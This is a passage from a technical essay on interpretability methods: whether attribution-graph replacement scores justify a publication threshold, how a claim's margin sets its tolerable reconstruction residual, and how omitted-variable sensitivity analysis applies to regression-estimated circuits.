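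Some measures could reject a dictionary with the right features. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin (2026) that used artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin scored an ideal dictionary that contained a quarter of the true features, with exactly the right activations. On a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the ideal one. A minimum score between theirs and the ideal dictionary's would have excluded the only dictionary known to be correct.

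Scores also vary by chance. When the audit repeated tests on a fixed dictionary with different random seeds, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the average score, depending on the test. The audit estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is reliable. If the standard deviation is 0.02, scores of 0.57 and 0.63 could come from equally good dictionaries, but only the second would meet a minimum of 0.60.

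### Setting prompts aside

Ameisen and colleagues found the graph scores useful for flagging prompts that their method handles badly and for tracking improvements in their dictionaries. They don't give a cut-off or treat the scores as quantities to optimise.

Their case studies relied much more on judgement. Shi and colleagues quote an estimate from the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The companion paper describes this as its authors' own judgement and hard to quantify. Selecting for satisfying insight is also a much stricter filter than many score cut-offs would be. Mazur and colleagues similarly kept the image-model graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis.

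Dropping a prompt because its graph has a low score can bias the conclusion, while flagging it is harmless if that leads someone to look more closely or train a better dictionary. Suppose a model uses one mechanism on 60 of 100 questions and another on the remaining 40, and the dictionary captures only the first. The graphs for those 40 questions will probably have low scores. If the researcher drops them, the first mechanism will appear to explain every case.

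The prompts that score badly are often the ones people most want to understand. A safety researcher might care more about the scrambled malware request than about a hundred ordinary prompts, even though it is an obvious candidate for exclusion. A study that excludes prompts by score should report how many it dropped, what they had in common, and how accurate the model was on them. Readers can then judge whether the claim covers the whole task or only the part that the dictionary represents well.

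### When should a researcher withdraw a claim?

A claimed path can be real even when the graph score is low, because a low score shows only that much of the influence comes from somewhere else. Evidence against the path has to come from an intervention that could have failed. What would count as failure is often unclear in advance, as another of the acronym experiments shows.

Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that seemed to promote an A in the second position of "DAG". Setting its activation to the negative of its usual value had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to minus five times the usual value had a clear effect. They reasonably attribute the weak first result to the group containing only one feature, compared with six in the group for the letter D, and to that feature acting on the output only through other features. But if a researcher can keep increasing the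 strength until the output changes, almost any feature with some connection to the output will pass. Choosing the strength beforehand, and applying the same strength to unrelated features, would make the test harder to pass.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the kind of test rather than by a number. To judge a feature's role in a mechanism, they count its being active at the same time as other features as weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. They count tests of alternative paths and controls for reconstruction error as stronger evidence.

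They also give a worked example of the dormant route described by Makelov and colleagues, in which a claim should be weakened even though the intervention worked. Suppose a model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates of an activation. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A, so the output is 1, and (0, 0, 0) on input B, so the output is 0. A researcher copies the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from A to B. The activation on B becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as if the edit had transferred the mechanism. But the model's outputs on A and B originally differed because of the third coordinate, which the edit left unchanged. The edit instead raised the output by changing the second coordinate from 0 to 1, although that coordinate is 0 on both original inputs.

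Checking which coordinate normally carries the difference would catch this, but a stricter limit on the residual wouldn't, because this can happen without any reconstruction error.

A failed intervention does not always invalidate a claim about a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating a feature the model uses may change nothing if another path can compensate. If an intervention has unwanted effects on other outputs, the feature may be less specific than the researcher thought, but its effect on the intended output is still real. Using a single threshold to decide when to withdraw a claim would treat these cases alike.

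### Should there be a common minimum?

A published minimum would prevent researchers from choosing their standard after seeing the results, give readers who don't work with dictionaries something simple to check, and catch dictionaries whose training had plainly failed. Shared defaults, even arbitrary ones, already make scores a little easier to compare. For example, two people who keep circuit-tracer's default settings prune their graphs by the same rule.

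The same replacement score can mean different things. Suppose every graph needed a score of at least 0.5. For the "telephone" prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph would pass with 0.61 and the per-layer one would fail with 0.37. But Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of perturbation effects in the original network about equally well. The per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the edit, although errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones. At least in this model, the minimum would have rejected a dictionary that predicted perturbations about as well as the one it accepted.

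Prompt length causes a similar problem. Among the conversations Der and colleagues studied, longer ones had higher graph scores but less accurate edge weights, so a fixed minimum score could have let through more graphs from long conversations, even though those graphs were less reliable.

Reconstruction errors are also hard to compare across dictionary types or sites. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE's error measures how well it reproduces a network state, while a transcoder's measures how well it reproduces a function. A ten per cent error in an SAE is therefore not equivalent to a ten per cent error in a transcoder, and the same percentage usually does more damage in the residual stream than in a single MLP's output.

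Shi and colleagues also warn against converting between measures. They list three that researchers have used to describe what dictionaries miss: the share of variance left unexplained, the share of influence that passes through error nodes, and the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. Each is a fraction of a different total. In the 18-layer model, 11.5% of the variance was unexplained and 39% of the influence passed through error nodes, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

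A minimum score for publication would also change how people train dictionaries, because using more active features would be an easy way to reach it. The comparison by Zhuo and colleagues suggests that doing so can raise a graph's scores even when reconstruction is worse.

For now, the case for reporting scores without a common minimum is stronger, because none of the cut-offs described here is based on a comparison with intervention results. Comparing scores with those results prompt by prompt could show whether a graph's predictions clearly get worse below a certain score. If accuracy declined gradually, any cut-off would still be a choice about how many errors to accept.

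A minimum score can still be useful within one study, where the model, dictionary, pruning and type of prompt stay the same. The researcher should choose it before seeing the results and report the scores of the graphs that fall below it. They can use it to decide which graphs to examine first, but should rely on interventions to decide which claims to keep.

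## How could a tolerable residual be worked out for a particular claim?

A researcher can work out a tolerance for a claim by finding how much the residual's contribution would have to change to make the claim false. Two claims about the same graph can have very different tolerances, because one may be much closer to failing than the other.

### Starting from the claim's margin

Suppose a feature has an input of 10 on some prompt: 5 from feature A, 2 from feature B and 3 from error nodes. It fires when its input is above 6. A researcher claims that the feature would not fire without A. Removing A leaves an input of 5, which is 1 below the threshold. If B's contribution stays the same, the claim holds as long as the error contribution rises by less than 1 when A is removed.

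In general,

margin = threshold − (total input − A's contribution)

The error nodes supply 30% of the input, but that percentage doesn't determine whether the claim is true. If the threshold were 9, the margin would be 4 and the error contribution could more than double without making the claim false, whereas at a threshold of 5.1 a rise of 0.1 would use up the whole margin.

To measure the rise, the researcher has to rerun the original network, because an attribution graph treats error nodes as constants:

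1. Run the network normally and record the error contribution to the target feature, which is 3 here.
2. Run it again with A's contribution subtracted from the activation and the residual at that site left in place. Let the later layers recompute everything, including attention and normalisation.
3. At each later site that feeds the target feature, apply the dictionary to the new activation and subtract the new reconstruction. Multiply these new residuals by the same weights as before, add up the results and subtract 3.

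Other changes can also reduce the margin. B may respond to the edit, inactive features may switch on, and the weights may change. Suppose the error contribution rises to 3.4 and a change in normalisation makes every input 10% larger. The target's input is then (2 + 3.4) × 1.1, or 5.94, so the claim only just holds.

Reconstruction error can't replace the rerun. Suppose the target responds to the activation through a weight vector of length 2, and removing A changes the residual by a vector of length 3. If the two vectors point the same way, the contribution rises by 6. If the change points in a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the effect is typically about 6/√2,304, or 0.125. The margin of 1 lies between these values, so the size of the change alone doesn't show whether the effect exceeds the margin.

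The rerun also shows directly whether the target feature fires, so the researcher no longer needs a tolerance for that prompt. The margin is more useful for deciding which claims to test first, since a graph can have thousands of edges, and for explaining why a claim failed. It also helps the researcher generalise to other prompts. For example, if the rise averages 0.4 over many prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and is roughly normally distributed, it will exceed a margin of 1 on about 2% of them.

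Li's experiments on Pythia-70M showed that later residuals react to edits, but he did not derive a tolerance for a claim. The margin calculation proposed here uses the same kind of measurement.

### Different claims allow different amounts of error

The claim that a path from A exists is the easiest to support. Removing A directly lowers the target's input by 5, so the other contributions would have to rise by 5 to cancel the effect completely, which is five times the margin for "A is needed". An analyst can test the claim by editing A in the original network while leaving the residual at A's site in place. A low replacement score doesn't rule the path out, and neither does an edit with no effect, since another path may have compensated.

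For a claim that A accounts for most of the input, the size of the residual matters directly. A supplies 5 of the 7 units that come from features, or 71%, but only half of the total. If p is A's share of the explained input and s is the share from error nodes, A's share of the total is p × (1 − s). This is above one half only if

s < 1 − 0.5/p

With p = 5/7, the error share has to be below 30%, so the example narrowly fails. With p = 0.9, the share could be as high as 44%.

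The same calculation works for paths from the prompt to the output, with the replacement score in place of 1 − s. The cross-layer transcoder's graph for the "telephone" prompt had a replacement score of 0.61, so a set of paths would need to carry more than 82% of the explained influence to account for most of the total. In the per-layer graph, with a score of 0.37, no set of explained paths from the prompt could account for most of the total. These shares use absolute values, so a researcher should also check circuit faithfulness with the error nodes removed.

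To claim that nothing else matters, a researcher first has to choose the smallest effect that would count, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose a model recommends a loan when the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no", and the smallest difference among the recommended loans is 0.4. To test whether gender affects the decision through the residual, the researcher can keep the features fixed and swap in the residuals from an otherwise identical application by someone of another gender. To keep the recommendation the same in the closest case, the swap has to lower the difference by less than 0.4.

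The relevant measure for this claim is therefore the effect of resampling the residual together with everything else outside the circuit. A low FVU or KL divergence on ordinary text is little evidence for the claim. The number of prompts also matters, because even if swapping changes none of 300 independently sampled decisions, the true rate of changes could still be about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/300).

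### How strong would an omitted variable have to be?

When a researcher estimates an edge by regression instead of intervention, the residual can bias the estimate. Economists and political scientists have the same problem with variables they never measured, and they use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong such a variable would have to be to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express this strength with two numbers. The first, R²_cause, is the share of the variance in the supposed cause that the omitted variable explains. The second, R²_effect, is the share it explains of the variance in the effect that remains after accounting for the cause. Both are calculated after controlling for any other variables in the regression. The bias is then

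|bias| = √(R²_effect × R²_cause / (1 − R²_cause)) × (sd of what remains of the effect / sd of what remains of the cause)

where sd is the standard deviation. An omitted variable has to be related to both the cause and the effect, since the bias is zero if either share is zero.

Their running example is a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher for pro-peace attitudes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain away the result. Researchers can then argue about whether an effect that large is plausible.

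Cinelli and Hazlett summarise this with the robustness value. If both shares are below this value, the omitted variable cannot reduce the estimate to zero. A researcher can calculate it from an ordinary regression table, using the estimate's t-value and the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients):

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

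A large t-value does not guarantee robustness. A t-value of 50 gives a robustness value of 62% with 2,500 degrees of freedom, but only 4.9% with a million. This matters for dictionaries because researchers can easily collect activations on millions of tokens, which makes even very weak relationships statistically significant.

The earlier omitted-variable example shows how this would work for a circuit. The regression of b on a gave a slope of 0.9, while the true effect was 0.5. The variance of b is 1.45, of which a explains 0.81 and the other 0.64 is unexplained. So f is √(0.81/0.64), or 1.125, and the robustness value is 66%. The residual explains 20% of the variance of a and all of the variance of b that a doesn't explain. Because the second share is above 66%, the robustness value alone doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

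A second measure from Cinelli and Hazlett does rule it out. It is the share of the cause's variance that an omitted variable would have to explain to account for the whole estimated path, if that variable also explained all the variance in the effect that the cause does not. This threshold equals the share of the effect's variance that the cause explains, here 0.81/1.45, or 56%. The residual explains only 20% of the variance in a, so the path exists. The full formula gives a bias of √(0.2/0.8) × 0.8, or 0.4, and subtracting this from the estimate recovers the true effect of 0.5.

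But if the claim required an effect of at least 0.6, it would fail. It would then tolerate a reduction of one third, from 0.9 to 0.6, and multiplying f by one third gives a robustness value of 31%. These calculations are illustrative and do not come from Cinelli and Hazlett, who developed their method for studies where the omitted variable is unknown.

A researcher who has the dictionary can calculate the residual and usually include it in the regression. Sensitivity analysis is most useful when this is impractical, for instance when a published circuit comes with t-values but no saved activations, or when the residual has thousands of coordinates and there are only a few hundred prompts. It can treat all the coordinates as a group because it allows for several omitted variables acting together. The R package *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024) does the calculations.

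Measuring how the residual relates to the known features is better than guessing its strength by comparison with one of them, for example by assuming that it matters no more than B. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons of this kind can mislead, and they provide formal bounds instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) also warns that earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong answers when the control variables are correlated with the omitted one, which can also happen with features and residuals.

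Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, apply similar reasoning to text embeddings, which, like dictionary reconstructions, discard some of the original information. They test whether two variables are still related after accounting for a text. If the researcher uses an embedding in place of the text, the discarded information can make the variables appear related when they are not. Thams and Lundborg prove that the resulting correlation is at most

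√(R²_X × R²_Y)

where the two terms are the shares of the remaining variance in each variable that the full text would explain. The researcher declares a tolerance for this quantity before running the test. If the shares are 20% and 5%, the limit is 0.1. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then imply a real one of at least 0.15, while a correlation of 0.08 could come entirely from the discarded information.

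Because the text is available, a researcher can use a richer embedding to show that the shares are at least a certain size. But the data can't rule out larger shares, so the tolerance remains an assumption. In experiments on text from a language model, they constructed the data so that the two variables had no real relationship once the text was known. Every embedding, including the model's own internal states, still biased the ordinary test. They did not test sparse dictionaries. To apply their limit to a dictionary, a researcher would replace the embedding with the feature activations and the text with the full activation.

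### Circuits estimated by regression

These methods apply most directly to circuits whose edges are regression coefficients. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, build such circuits with a method called CircuitLasso. They record feature activations on many prompts, average them over the tokens of each prompt, and predict each feature at a later layer from all the features at an earlier one. The regression minimises

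squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The second term, a lasso penalty, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the nonzero coefficients become the circuit's edges. CircuitLasso needs one run of the network per prompt and no interventions, so it is fast enough for large dictionaries.

Yin and colleagues tested its accuracy on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. It added or missed an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 and 3.61 for two methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, and it took a third as long as the more accurate of those two. But these tests used the networks' own components rather than a dictionary, so they involved no reconstruction error and don't show how accurate the edges between SAE features are.

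Yin and colleagues studied SAE features in GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from a dataset about grammatical acceptability. One edge linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They consider this a spurious correlation, which probably arose because the two often appear in the same sentences. The method can therefore mistake a correlation produced by a shared cause for an effect of one feature on another, although the shared cause need not be in the residual.

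CircuitLasso does not include the SAE's reconstruction error as a predictor. If the error is correlated with the included features, it changes their coefficients; otherwise, its contribution to a later feature goes into the regression's unexplained part. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately and that edge weights are not exact causal effects. They argue that the circuit is still a conservative map of the strongest dependencies, because the penalty removes weak ones regardless of their source.

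The penalty makes the map conservative about weak relationships by removing small coefficients, but it doesn't do the same for confounded ones, because an omitted variable can make a coefficient large. Suppose a feature has no effect on b, but the residual, which the regression omits, has a weight of 4 and a covariance of 0.1 with the feature. If the feature's variance is 1, the regression slope is 4 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.4. With a single predictor of variance 1, the penalty subtracts a constant from this slope. If the constant is 0.3, a false edge of 0.1 remains. A negative covariance can instead cancel a real effect, so that a true edge disappears.

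A researcher could add the residual's coordinates to each regression without penalising them and see which edges change. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates at each layer, which is manageable with 8,551 sentences. Calculating robustness values takes more care, because the lasso shrinks its coefficients and doesn't produce ordinary t-values. A researcher could use half of the sentences to select edges, then use the other half to fit an ordinary regression with only those edges. Yin and colleagues report neither check.

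### Separating the omitted-variable term

Even without an omitted variable, a regression coefficient may not predict what happens when someone edits a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare two predictions of how an edit changes the log probability of an answer. One comes from a regression of the output on the activation's component along a feature's direction at the last token. The other multiplies the edit by the output's gradient on each prompt and averages the results, which gives the edit's effect if it is small. They prove that

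regression prediction − gradient prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual is unrelated to the dictionary's residual. It measures the error from fitting a straight line to a curved response. The omitted-variable term arises when parts of the activation that the edit leaves alone vary together with the part the regression uses, or when the edit changes parts the regression ignores. The last term arises when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

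| Source of the gap | Example | Regression prediction | Gradient prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein residual | The output is x³, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two coordinates are always equal, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | The output is x²/4, x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

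The result holds for prompts with the same task, answer and length. It assumes that the output is a smooth function of the activation, that the regression's target is this output (possibly rescaled and with added noise), and that the relevant variances are finite. The edit must also leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The equation is exact, but the gradient prediction is close to the real effect only when the edit is small enough.

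On four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, the median gradient prediction was 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression coefficient. The omitted-variable term was typically 41–59% as large as the coefficient, and the Stein residual 58–92%. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so regressions on more data might do better. Still, the size of the Stein residual suggests that a high robustness value is not enough to trust a regression edge, because it covers only the omitted variable.

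Guo and colleagues' omitted-variable term does not measure what the dictionary misses. It combines other features, other token positions and the reconstruction error, because the regression leaves all of them out. But a researcher could separate the dictionary's share. For an edit that adds one unit of a feature's direction, it is

(average gradient) · cov(e, s) / var(s)

where s is the activation's component along that direction and e is the reconstruction error. This split follows from writing the activation as reconstruction plus error, and is not part of their paper. It has the same form as the omitted-variable bias in the earlier example, with the gradient in place of w_e.
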